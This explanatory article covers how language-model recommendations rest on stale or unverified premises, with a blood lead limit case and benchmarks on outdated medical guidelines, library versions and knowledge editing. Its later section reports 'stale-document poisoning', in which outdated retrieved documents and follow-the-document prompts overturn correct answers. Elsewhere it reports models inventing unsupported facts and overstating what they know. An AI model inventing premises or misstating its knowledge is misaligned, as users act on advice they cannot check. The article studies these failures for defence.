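# Detecting Stale or Unverified Premises in Language-Model Recommendations

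## What a stale or unverified premise is

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to write answers. People ask these models for recommendations, such as whether two medicines can be taken together, whether a contract clause is lawful, or what a factory should do about a test result. Each recommendation depends on premises, which are the facts, conditions or assumptions that must hold for the advice to be good. Some premises appear in the answer, but others are unstated, such as which country's law applies.

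A stale premise was once true but no longer holds at the time of the decision. An unverified premise may be true, but neither the model nor a person has checked it against a suitable source. Either can appear in a polished, well-reasoned answer, so a close reading will often miss it. To find it, someone has to check the answer against outside facts, such as the rule in force or the current price.

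### Premises and conclusions

A recommendation is an argument whose conclusion is an action. Suppose a model advises a traveller to buy a rail pass because the pass costs 50 euros, separate tickets for the same trips cost 60, and the traveller wants to spend less. Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. If the railway raised the price of the pass to 70 euros last month, the argument is still valid but no longer sound, and the traveller overpays by 10 euros. Rechecking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake. Practical advice also tends to need an unstated premise that no other fact counts against the action. That premise could be false here if, for example, the traveller is about to cancel half the trips.

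A wrong premise does not always make the advice wrong. If the price had risen only to 55 euros, the pass would still be the cheaper choice. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026), a set of test requests to recommendation assistants, defines a premise as a condition, constraint, assumption or factual claim on which the user's request depends. It calls a premise necessary if its absence or falsity changes whether the task is "uniquely solvable, verifiable, executable, or safe". If we apply this idea to the answer instead of the request, a necessary premise is one whose falsity would change the recommendation.

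To test for this, a reviewer can replace the premise with the true value and work through the argument again. The result also depends on the person. If the pass costs 55 euros, a traveller who would otherwise spend 60 euros on tickets should still buy it, but one who would spend 52 euros should not. If nobody knows the true value yet, the reviewer can try the plausible values and check whether the advice still holds for all of them.

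### Stale, unverified, false and fabricated premises

The premises behind a rail pass recommendation can be faulty in four ways. The price of 50 euros is stale if the railway charged it until last month. The number of trips is unverified if the traveller typed it from memory and nobody checked it against a calendar. The premise that the pass covers the airport line is false from the start if the pass has never covered it, even if many travel sites say it does. If the model adds that pass holders may take a bicycle for free, when no source mentions bicycles, it has fabricated a premise.

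Chen and colleagues illustrate fabrication with a reader who asks for a book with a font size above 12 points. The catalogue data given to the model has no field for font size. A passive assistant recommends a book anyway and makes up a font size.

These labels can overlap, because "stale" and "false from the start" describe whether a premise is true, while "unverified" and "fabricated" describe where it came from and what anyone did to confirm it. A stale price is often unverified too, and an invented font size could be correct by luck. The distinctions matter because they call for different checks. A search for the source of a stale premise will usually find one that looks respectable, and only its date will show the problem. A search for the source of a fabricated premise will find nothing. If a premise was false from the start, the first source someone consults may contain the same error.

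### A blood lead level of 15

In *LLMLagBench*, a benchmark that estimates where a model's training data ends, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B-Instruct an indirect question: do blood lead levels of 15 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL) in manufacturing workers require intervention? The model, which Meta released in July 2024, answered from US workplace standards, whose thresholds are much higher. It did not mention the limit of 15 µg/dL that the European Union adopted in 2024, or indicate any doubt about how current its knowledge was. This is a single answer from an old model, so it illustrates a kind of error but does not measure how often models make it.

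The US standards that Pęzik and colleagues call outdated are still law, although the medical evidence behind them has aged. The federal rule for general industry, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued in 1978, applies to factories under federal jurisdiction. It requires an employer to test a worker's blood at least every two months once a result reaches 40, and to move the worker away from lead exposure if two tests in a row show 60 or more, or if recent results average 50 or more. A level of 15 triggers neither duty. In its *Advance Notice of Proposed Rule Making (ANPRM)* (2022), OSHA acknowledged that adults can suffer harm at levels below those at which its rule requires removal, and even below the 40 at which a removed worker may return.

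Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/869* (2024), signed on 13 March 2024, the binding limit for lead in workers' blood is 30 µg/dL until 31 December 2028 and 15 µg/dL from 1 January 2029. Pęzik and colleagues omit this transitional period when they write that 15 "now represents" the EU's limit. The directive also requires medical surveillance of any worker above 9 µg/dL, and of women of childbearing age above 4.5 µg/dL or above the national reference value for people who do not work with lead, where a country has one.

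A directive sets out what member states' own laws must achieve, and the states had until 9 April 2026 to change theirs. The previous EU limit, set by the European Union's *Council Directive 98/24/EC* (1998), was 70. Ireland moved from 70 to 30 on 10 April 2026, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Limits down for on-the-job lead exposure* (2026). Greece took longer. iefimerida's *Νέο πλαίσιο για την προστασία των εργαζομένων από επικίνδυνες χημικές ουσίες* (2026) reported the decree with the new lead limits on 23 October, half a year after the deadline. The parent directive has since come up for another revision, which could in principle have changed the figures again. But EPRS's *Sixth review of the Carcinogens, Mutagens and Reprotoxic Substances Directive (CMRD)* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, lists cobalt, polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, 1,4-dioxane,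 isoprene and welding fumes, and does not list lead.

American states differ too. Michigan lowered its removal threshold to 30 in December 2018. California revised its standards on 1 January 2025, aiming to keep most exposed workers below 10, according to the state public health department's page *California Lead Legislation and Regulations*.

| Place and period | Rule on blood lead (µg/dL) | Effect of a reading of 15 |
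|---|---|---|
| Ireland, before 10 April 2026 | Limit of 70 | Below the limit |
| EU directive, 9 April 2026 to 31 December 2028 | Limit of 30; medical surveillance above 9 | Medical surveillance |
| EU directive, from 1 January 2029 | Limit of 15; medical surveillance above 9 | Medical surveillance; exactly at the limit |
| US federal rule, general industry | More frequent tests from 40; removal at 60, or at an average of 50 | Neither |
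| Michigan, since December 2018 | Removal at 30 | No removal |
| California, since January 2025 | Goal of below 10 for most exposed workers | Above the goal |

The same sentence, "the limit is 15", is therefore false for an EU factory in December 2026 and will be true there in 2029. A premise can be wrong because it is not yet true, so someone who replaces a stale figure with the newest one can introduce a new error. Pęzik and colleagues are still right that the model's guidance would mislead a European employer, but today it is wrong because of the surveillance threshold of 9. A reading of 15 is half the current limit but above that threshold, so the employer must still act.

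A premise can be wrong without being necessary to the conclusion. If a model wrongly applies the federal removal threshold of 60 to a worker in Michigan whose reading is 15, it still concludes correctly that the worker need not be removed. If the reading is 35, the same mistake would leave the worker in a job that state law requires them to leave.

The model's answer depended on at least these premises:

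1. The workers' blood lead really is 15 µg/dL.
2. They work in the United States, in a place where the federal rule applies and no stricter state rule does.
3. The federal thresholds are the ones the model gave.
4. Those thresholds are in force on the day the employer acts.
5. A legal threshold is the right test of whether to intervene, whatever the medical evidence indicates about lower levels.
6. None of the workers belongs to a group with a stricter threshold, such as women of childbearing age under the EU directive.

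Only the first of these came from the question. The model supplied the others, some of them without stating them.

### How premises enter an answer

Most of what a model can state without help comes from training. During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text in its training data. Facts that occur often in the data affect those numbers. The model does not keep dated copies of the documents, so a rule from 1978 and its replacement can both influence the same sentence. Developers also cannot easily replace one fact with another. Pęzik and colleagues explain that further training on new text can damage what a model learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, so developers of large models rarely make major updates.

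The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. Meta gives December 2023 for Llama 3.1 70B, but in tests by Pęzik and colleagues, the model's knowledge of the news fell away at the start of September 2023. By either date, the model could not have learned from its training that the EU adopted a new lead directive in March 2024. But the cutoff explains only part of what is wrong with the answer. Michigan had changed its thresholds five years earlier, and OSHA had published its doubts about its own rule in 2022. Much of the information from before a model's cutoff is already out of date. A later cutoff may well bring the 2024 directive into the training data, but the same problem will arise with the next directive.

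The second route is retrieval, in which the system around the model searches the web or a document collection before the model answers and places the results in the model's input. The model can then use a directive that was not in its training data. Retrieved premises may themselves be outdated or incomplete. A search for lead limits may turn up a page from 2023, or a news item that gives the figure of 15 and leaves out the transitional period. The system also has to run the search, and Pęzik and colleagues warn that systems with search may fail to detect that a question depends on the date. The lead question contains no word such as "current" or "latest", so a system could easily treat it as a matter of settled medical knowledge.

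Some assistants also have a memory, a set of notes from earlier conversations that the software adds to the model's input in later ones. A note may record that the user manages a battery plant in Ohio. If the user later takes over a plant in Ireland and doesn't mention it, the old note will steer the model towards US law. The note was accurate when the software saved it, and the user may have forgotten it exists.

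The last route is the user's own request, which is how the reading of 15 arrived here. The model could not compare it with a laboratory report, and even the report would leave some doubt. OSHA accepts laboratories whose results are accurate to within 15 percent or 6 micrograms per 100 millilitres, whichever is greater, at 95 percent confidence, so the true level behind a reading of 15 may be anywhere from 9 to 21. A request can also contain a presupposition, which is a premise the user takes for granted instead of asserting. A user who writes "Since 15 is under the limit, how soon should we test again?" is asking only about timing. Anyone who answers the question directly accepts both that 15 is under the limit and that being under the limit is what matters.

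### Why fluent wording is no sign of a check

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, choosing each one according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. The process is the same whether a figure comes from a directive the system has just fetched, a partly memorized web page, or no source at all. Checking a premise is a separate step, in which a system or a person finds a suitable source and compares the premise with it. The sentence "removal is required at 60 µg/dL" can therefore read the same whether or not it has been checked.

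Probability theory gives a more exact form of the point. Let the prior odds be the odds, before reading the answer, that somebody has checked a premise. After reading it, the odds should be

odds after reading = prior odds × P(this wording | checked) ÷ P(this wording | not checked).

If models write just as smoothly about unchecked premises as about checked ones, smooth writing is not evidence that a premise was checked. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a reader who began with odds of one to three that someone had checked the threshold should still hold those odds after reading the answer, however assured it sounds. Chen and colleagues similarly observe that a recommendation assistant that overlooks a faulty premise may still write a fluent and seemingly helpful answer.

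Explicit expressions of doubt are a partial exception, since a model may produce them more often when its knowledge is thin. When instructed to write "I don't know" where appropriate, Llama 3.1 70B declined to answer 86 percent of news questions from after September 2023. The same model answered the lead question without a caveat. Unlike a question about last month's news, a question about lead in the blood contains no obvious sign that it requires recent knowledge. Such doubt also depends on how familiar the material is to the model, and a model can be thoroughly familiar with a rule that no longer applies. Better evidence of a check lies outside the prose, in a log of the system's search, in the fetched document and its date, or in a note from a person who compared the figure with the law.

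## How outdated knowledge persists in a model

Outdated facts persist in a language model because old statements usually outnumber new ones in the training data, and because few statements include the dates between which they are true.

### Why old statements outnumber new ones

Suppose websites state the current legal limit at a steady rate. If the old limit stood for T months and the new one for t months before the data ends, the new limit makes up t / (T + t) of all the statements. The standard measure of prediction error is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If the old limit stood for ten years and changed six months before the cutoff, a model that matched those frequencies exactly would give the new limit a probability of 6/126, or about 5 percent. Each statement of the new limit would have to count 20 times as much as a statement of the old one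 to raise that probability to one half.

A model's prediction depends on more than how often each figure appears in its training text. A year or the name of a new law in the question shifts the prediction, and developers give some text extra weight. But a sentence such as "the limit is 70" rarely includes the dates for which it is valid, so the training text provides little evidence of when each figure applies.

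Real training data shows a similar imbalance. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, searched Dolma, an open collection of training text, for the titles of medical evidence reviews by the Cochrane organization. Titles of older reviews tended to appear more often. They also put 512 questions to eight models released between August 2023 and January 2025. On each question, Cochrane's reviewers had changed their verdict between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". The models gave the outdated verdict in 32 to 41 percent of answers. Picking one of the three verdicts at random would produce the outdated one a third of the time, so this is weak evidence that the models favor old verdicts. The full set of 16,501 questions provides stronger evidence, because the average score for every year after 2016 was lower than for any earlier year, even though the models' training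 data ran into 2023.

New collections of web pages also contain old text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) took monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and measured which month's version each model predicted best. The training data of the RedPajama models included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet these models best predicted the versions from 2019. Cheng and colleagues found two causes. New web crawls contain much old material, and the filters that remove duplicates miss pages that differ slightly, so several old versions of an article can remain beside the latest one.

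### TempoMed-Bench: a test on changing medical guidelines

The most detailed measurements come from medicine, where professional societies date their guidelines and later replace them. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TempoMed-Bench, a benchmark built from 23,195 articles. Language models arranged the articles into 3,411 sequences of guideline versions, each covering one topic and one issuing organization. Where the full texts were available, one model extracted differences between the current version and an older one, and a second model checked them. The resulting 721 multiple-choice questions each offer the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

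The table gives the percentage of each kind of answer for four of the 14 models. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is one of the two strongest, so the scores do not show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

| Model | Current | Outdated | Other wrong option | "I don't know" | Invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
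| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9 | 25.3 | 14.0 | 5.6 | 0.2 |

GPT-4o scored far below GPT-5 mainly because it declined to answer so often. When the models chose one of the two guideline versions, GPT-5 chose the outdated one 18 percent of the time, GPT-4o 14 percent and Llama 3.1 8B 32 percent.

These averages cover "current" guidelines issued as early as 2008, which have had many years to accumulate citations. When Guan and colleagues sorted the questions by the year of the current guideline, accuracy fell in roughly a straight line towards the present, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. They suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in the training text. The decline before the cutoff is the more important finding, though noise could hide a modest extra drop at the cutoff because there are only about 38 questions per year on average.

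A published cutoff is a poor dividing line between safe and unsafe answers. Suppose a pharmacist asks a model with a September 2024 cutoff about a guideline that a society revised in 2023. The revision had little time to spread before the training data ended, while the old version may have had a decade, so the pharmacist shouldn't assume that the model has learned the new one. If a rule changed only a year or two before the cutoff, the pharmacist should check the recommendation almost as carefully as if the rule had changed afterwards. The cutoff is still useful for identifying later changes, which a model without search can get right only by inference or luck.

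The benchmark also tested whether models connect a recommendation with the period when it applied. When a question asked for the older guideline by its year, accuracy was only 25 to 54 percent of that for current guidelines. In another test, Guan and colleagues took pairs of old and new recommendations and asked, for every year from 2000 to 2026, whether the model agreed with each one under the guideline then in force. The correct pattern is a single switch from the old recommendation to the new in the year of the update. GPT-5 produced this pattern for 3.6 percent of the pairs, and for 78 percent its answers followed no coherent pattern. Judging by the percentages, the sample was probably only 55 pairs, and each pair required 54 answers, so a few inconsistent answers could disrupt a pattern. Even so, such a model's memory is not a reliable way to check whether a doctor's decision in 2018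 followed the guidance of the time.

Search tools did not reliably improve accuracy. In a separate comparison, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 79.7 percent of the time without tools, 85.3 percent with ToolUniverse, a set of scientific search tools, and 76.6 percent with Biomni, a biomedical research assistant. GPT-4.1's score changed by about one point in either direction. The largest gain was on questions about historical guidelines, where ToolUniverse raised GPT-5's score from 38 to 52 percent. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the system had retrieved both the right guideline and documents that conflicted with it.

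### Finding where a model's knowledge ends

A developer's published cutoff date may be inaccurate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the date may cover only the main body of training text and leave out material collected later, so a model's knowledge can extend a few months past it. LLMLagBench, the benchmark behind the blood lead example, instead estimates the cutoff from a model's answers.

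Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a model draft some 8,400 questions from them. They selected 1,713 by hand, keeping those whose answers nobody could have predicted, such as the date Disney announced Bob Iger's return as chief executive. A language model serving as judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer. Its scores agreed well with those of two human raters (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

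An algorithm called PELT then looks for sudden changes in the scores, ordered by the date of the event. It divides the series into segments and chooses the breakpoints that minimize

misfit within the segments + penalty × number of breakpoints.

The penalty stops the algorithm from treating every fluctuation as a boundary. A large drop in the average score marks a likely end of the training data. The results often differ from both the developer's date and the date the model gives when someone asks it:

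| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

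Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such early drops may mark the end of a first training phase, followed by more selective updates, but their results show a drop on 19 or 26 February 2023 for models from nine different developers, who are unlikely to have all ended a training phase in the same fortnight. Harder questions from that point on, or a change in the web data that the developers share, could better explain the shared timing. PELT also fits steps to the data, so it will tend to report steps even where knowledge declines gradually.

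News scores drop steeply at the end, while guideline scores decline gradually. The kind of fact may explain much of this difference. About ten outlets covered the average LLMLagBench story when it happened, whereas citations of a guideline build up over years. A model can therefore be nearly up to date on major news and several years behind on clinical advice.

### What models report about the year and their own knowledge

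A model could make some allowance for old knowledge if it kept track of the current year. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured this in two ways. One was to ask the model for the year. The other was to give it an opening such as "In 2019 there" and see whether it expected a past-tense verb next. They define the implied current year as the first year y for which

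P(was or were | y) < P(is, are or will | y).

Across 13 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, this year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data.

Many assistants receive today's date in a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a small model, OLMo2-1B, to use a year given in its system prompt, then tested it with 351 years. The model stated the right year 94.6 percent of the time, but its choice of tense matched that year in only 1.7 percent of cases. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 100 and 53 percent. Further training and direct changes to the parameters also failed to reliably change both the stated year and the year implied by the model's tense. An assistant can state today's date correctly while its wording still follows the period of its training data. This could plausibly make its advice more outdated,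 but the experiments did not test that.

Models' statements about what they know are informative but unreliable. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,226 dated facts about US inflation, interest rates, share prices and similar figures from 1999 to 2026. They first asked the model for each value in a multiple-choice question. Separately, they asked it to choose a value together with either "I know this value" or "I do not know this value".

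GPT-5 answered 76 percent of the 1,340 scored facts correctly, compared with about 27 percent for guessing. It labeled only 38 percent of the full set as known, or about 45 percent of the 1,340, judging by other figures in the study. It was right on 95 percent of the facts it labeled as known and 61 percent of those it labeled as unknown. Llama 3.3 70B instead overstated its knowledge. Its accuracy fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021, but it kept labeling facts as known until early 2023, seven quarters later. LLMLagBench puts the same model's knowledge boundary for news at September 2023, so one model can have very different boundaries for different subjects. For GPT-5, the measured boundary matched OpenAI's stated date of September 2024.

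Qian and colleagues also told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the month before each figure appeared. The share of answers the model labelled as prior knowledge fell from 39 to 1 percent, while accuracy fell only from 76 to 75 percent. The instruction therefore changed the labels but had little effect on recall. Even if a model correctly labels last year's interest rate as prior knowledge, that does not make the rate the right basis for a mortgage recommendation today.

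### Deprecated functions and old library versions

Programmers build on libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that their maintainers keep revising. Public registries record when each version came out, so researchers can measure how far a model's choices lag. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks and asked them to write a version number beside each library they used. The median lag behind a model's own cutoff ranged from 9 to 31 months across the models. Both ends of this range are doubtful because the researchers got those two models' cutoffs by asking the models themselves. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, has a published cutoff of August 2025 and had a median lag of about 16 months.

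The models also converged on the same few versions. 75 percent of references to "requests", a library for fetching web pages, were to version 2.31.0, although more than 50 versions exist. Wang and colleagues give much the same explanation as for medical guidelines. A version that has been out for years appears in far more documentation and project files than a recent one.

An old package version can fail visibly, for example when it needs distutils, a component that Python removed in version 3.12. The missing component alone stopped between 8 and 134 of each model's programs from installing. An old version with a known security flaw is harder to notice because it may install and run normally. Between 37 and 56 percent of tasks included at least one such version, and for each model, at least 72 percent of the flaws were public before that model's cutoff.

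The share of affected tasks probably overstates the models' part in the problem, because Wang and colleagues chose only libraries with at least one recorded flaw and filled in the latest release as of February 2026 when a model named no version. The flawed version they counted most often, Django 6.0.1, came out in January 2026, too late for most of the ten models to have learned of it, so the researchers probably filled in many of those cases themselves. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but supplying version numbers from an outside source substantially reduced exposure to flawed versions.

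Models also recommend deprecated functions, which a library's maintainers advise against using and often plan to remove. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites an earlier study that found that 37.4 percent of the functions GPT-3.5 suggested were deprecated. GPT-3.5 is now very old, so the figure may not apply to current models.

Telling a model about a change does not always solve the problem. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 mostly small or older models, including GPT-4o mini, on 270 library changes made after their training. When the models received a short note describing the change, about 75 percent of the programs made at least some use of the updated function, and 43 percent of those ran. Full documentation raised the share that ran to 66 percent. Old knowledge explains only part of the problem. Among the programs that did not adopt the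 update, 16 percent used the old function, while 42 percent left out the required function.

### What retraining and editing can fix

A new model trained on later data will know more recent facts. Starting in December 2023, *DyKnow* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024) compared 24 models on 130 changing facts, such as who leads a country or which club an athlete plays for. GPT-2, from 2019, gave outdated answers for 42 percent of them, and GPT-4, from 2023, for 13 percent. But later models were not always more current, and OLMo 7B, from 2024, gave outdated answers for 36 percent. Developers can also make a model favor newer facts by ending its training with newer text. Van Adrichem and colleagues observed that the year implied by verb tense in two OLMo2 models moved forward by two years after a second, smaller stage of training on selected text. But facts that changed shortly before the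 new cutoff will still be rare in the training data.

Knowledge editing is a cheaper alternative that changes a small part of the parameters to replace one fact. In a simplified picture, a layer of the model is a matrix W that turns a vector k, representing a subject, into a vector Wk that carries a fact about it. To make the layer produce a new vector v instead, an editor can replace W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

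Multiplying W′ by k then gives v. For another subject with vector q, the output changes by (v − Wk)(kᵀq) / (kᵀk), which is zero only if k and q are at right angles or the edit changes nothing. An edit can therefore disturb facts about similar subjects, and these disturbances can add up. The editing method ROME uses a refined form of this update that limits the side effects.

Model editing has worked less well in realistic tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), ROME's success rate on one set of questions was 0.955 under the usual evaluation and 0.585 under one closer to real use. Mousavi and colleagues found that four editing methods did little to reduce outdated answers. Newer methods hold up better, though mostly at a small scale. The method in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) scored 67.3 percent after 20 successive edits to Llama 3.1 8B and 59.2 percent after 40. The method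 in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) teaches new facts through short narratives, and earlier edits faded only modestly over five batches.

*WikiBigEdit* (2025) drew 500,000 question-answer pairs from six months of changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. At this scale, retrieval or continued training could outperform editing individual facts in the model. Editing is more promising for a short list of known changes, such as the replacements for a library's deprecated functions.

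Someone also has to know that a fact has changed before they can edit it, although researchers are developing probes that look for signs of outdated facts in a model's internal states. The edit doesn't record how long the new fact will remain true. If a developer edited a model to give the EU's current blood lead limit of 30, the answer would become wrong on 1 January 2029 unless the model was edited again.

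## Outdated documents and memories that override correct answers

Retrieval is the usual remedy for old knowledge, but it can also supply an outdated rule. Many retrieval systems convert the question and each document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then rank the documents by how close their numbers are to the question's. Two versions of a guideline cover the same subject in similar words, so the old one ranks about as high as the new one.

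*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often search ranks outdated facts above current ones, using 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. A store kept every version of each fact, and each question asked for the current one. On the 468 facts reserved for testing, a common similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53 percent of the time and the current version first 46 percent of the time.

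An outdated document can do worse than fail to help. It can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### Stale-document poisoning

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) named this effect in *Stale-Document Poisoning*. The document that causes it is authentic and was once correct. They collected 317 reversals of official advice or rules: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. A typical reversal is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. Each item has a question, a current answer, an outdated answer, and two short documents in the same format, one supporting each answer.

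The researchers first asked each question without a document and kept only the items the model answered correctly. They then added the outdated document and asked again:

poisoning rate = answers that turn wrong after the outdated document ÷ answers that were right without it.

This leaves out questions the model would have got wrong anyway. A judge model labeled each answer current, outdated or unclear, and unclear answers counted as wrong. Its labels matched human labels on 185 of 200 answers.

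The wording around the document had a large effect on the poisoning rate. In one comparison on the medical questions, the heading either gave only the document's year or also called it the "most current" documentation. Half of the prompts also told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge. The table gives the rates in percent.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
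| Neutral heading | 37 | 30 |
| "Most current" heading | 61 | 34 |
| Neutral heading and instruction to follow | 75 | 66 |
| "Most current" heading and instruction to follow | 76 | 66 |

A developer might well write such an instruction so that new documents can correct a model's old knowledge. If the document is older than the model's knowledge, the same instruction roughly doubles the damage.

With the instruction in place, the rates for four open models across the four fields ranged from 17 to 91 percent. Llama 3.1 70B had both the lowest rate, in software, and the highest, in medicine, and larger models were not consistently safer than small ones. Strong knowledge of the subject did not protect a model either. The April 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly without a document, but got 74 of them wrong when given one outdated document. It lost fewer of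 its correct answers in the other fields, with 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. One possible reason is that a court ruling is a definite event that a model can recall, while a medical recommendation could plausibly have changed again.

The GPT-5.5 prompt probably included the instruction to follow the document, as in the other comparisons across fields. If so, the 74 reversals partly measure compliance with a misleading prompt. The neutral rates of 30 and 37 percent are a better guide to ordinary retrieval, although they come from two small models released in 2024. The documents were also single-sentence recommendations with a year attached, without the withdrawal notice or other clues that a full guideline page may contain.

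Given the instruction and the current medical document, each of six open models answered at least 86 of the 87 questions correctly. Adding the document corrected 97 to 100 percent of the answers each model had got wrong without it. The models can therefore use a document well, but they are poor at judging whether it is still current.

These counts allow a rough estimate of how much outdated material a system can tolerate. Suppose current documents would correct c wrong answers, outdated ones would spoil p right answers, and a share s of the retrieved documents is outdated. Retrieval then lowers accuracy when s × p is greater than (1 − s) × c, or

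s > c / (c + p).

For Llama 3.1 8B on the medical questions, c was 32 and p was 37, so retrieval helps if fewer than 46 percent of the documents are outdated. GPT-5.5 had at most four wrong answers to correct and 74 right ones to lose, so its threshold was about 5 percent. These thresholds apply only to questions whose answers have changed and to this kind of prompt. But the better a model already knows a subject, the fewer answers a current document can correct and the more an outdated one can make wrong.

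### Why a publication date is not enough

An obvious remedy is to show the model the date of each document. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 50 reversals for which an official source established when the old recommendation stopped applying. The model saw the same old document, the same question and the same two answer options twice. Only the evaluation date, the day on which the question is supposed to arise, was different. It fell once before the change, when the document was still valid, and once after it. The researchers then calculated

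gap = share of old answers while the document is valid − share of old answers after it has expired.

A model that always switches at the right time scores 1, and one that ignores the evaluation date scores 0. In two other versions of the test, the prompt also included the date the document stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
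|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates only, the two large models switched from the old answer to the new one in 6 and 7 of the 50 cases. When the prompt gave the end date, Qwen2.5-72B switched in all 50 cases with either the sentence or the table, and Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 with the sentence and all 50 with the table.

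The low scores in the first column are partly due to missing information in the prompt. A publication date only marks when a recommendation began, so even a careful human reader without outside knowledge could not tell whether a 2015 guideline lapsed in 2018 or still applies. Once the prompt gives an end date, the model only has to compare two dates. The near-perfect scores show that large models can apply a validity period, but someone still has to find out what that period is.

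Asking the model whether a document is outdated is a weak safeguard. When asked to judge each medical document, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated ones as superseded, but it gave 39 of the 87 current ones the same label. Qwen2.5-7B called 76 of the outdated ones "uncertain". These verdicts did little to protect the answers. In separate prompts that told the models to follow the document, Llama answered incorrectly on 35 of 53 questions it could otherwise answer, and Qwen on 36 of the 49 whose documents it had called uncertain.

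Each source should have a label, in the text the model reads, that gives the period in which the source applies. For the blood lead limit, a label could read: "EU limit 30 µg/dL, applies 9 April 2026 to 31 December 2028; 15 µg/dL from 1 January 2029; checked 1 December 2026." If nobody knows when a rule will end, the label can still include the date someone last confirmed the rule was in force.

Labeling facts as outdated helps only if the software uses the labels. Graphiti, a memory system for AI assistants, marks stored facts as invalid when newer ones replace them. In Murshed's tests, it marked 157 of 179 replaced facts, but its default search didn't use the marks and ranked the current fact first only 35 percent of the time. When Murshed changed the search to use them, the figure rose to 83 percent.

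A wrong label on a stored note can mislead a model more than no label. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave small Qwen3 models an authoritative entry, such as a calendar showing a meeting in Room B, alongside an old note that put it in Room A. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, never followed the unlabeled note. In the most misleading version, where the note appeared newer than the calendar entry, the same model followed the note every time. A one-day difference in the dates produced most of the effect, and larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones. An assistant could accidentally cause the same problem by rewriting its notes and stamping an old fact with today's date. The date on a label should therefore record when someone confirmed the fact, not when the software saved it.

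### Ranking newer documents first

Another remedy acts before the model reads anything. A re-ranker is a program that reorders the search results. The one that Ahmed and colleagues tested takes the four best matches and gives each document the score

0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement wording.

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. The last term counts only if the document explicitly says that one rule replaces another. The collection held one current and two outdated documents for each question. The table shows how the poisoning rate, in percent, changed from ordinary similarity search to the re-ranker.

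| Field and model | Correct dates | No dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64 → 54 | 67 → 66 |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70 → 61 | 75 → 71 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 61 → 56 | 60 → 57 |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62 → 53 | 49 → 51 |

With correct dates, the gain was 4.6 to 10 percentage points, and three of the four improvements were statistically significant. Without dates, none of the changes was statistically significant. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document and did worse than ordinary search.

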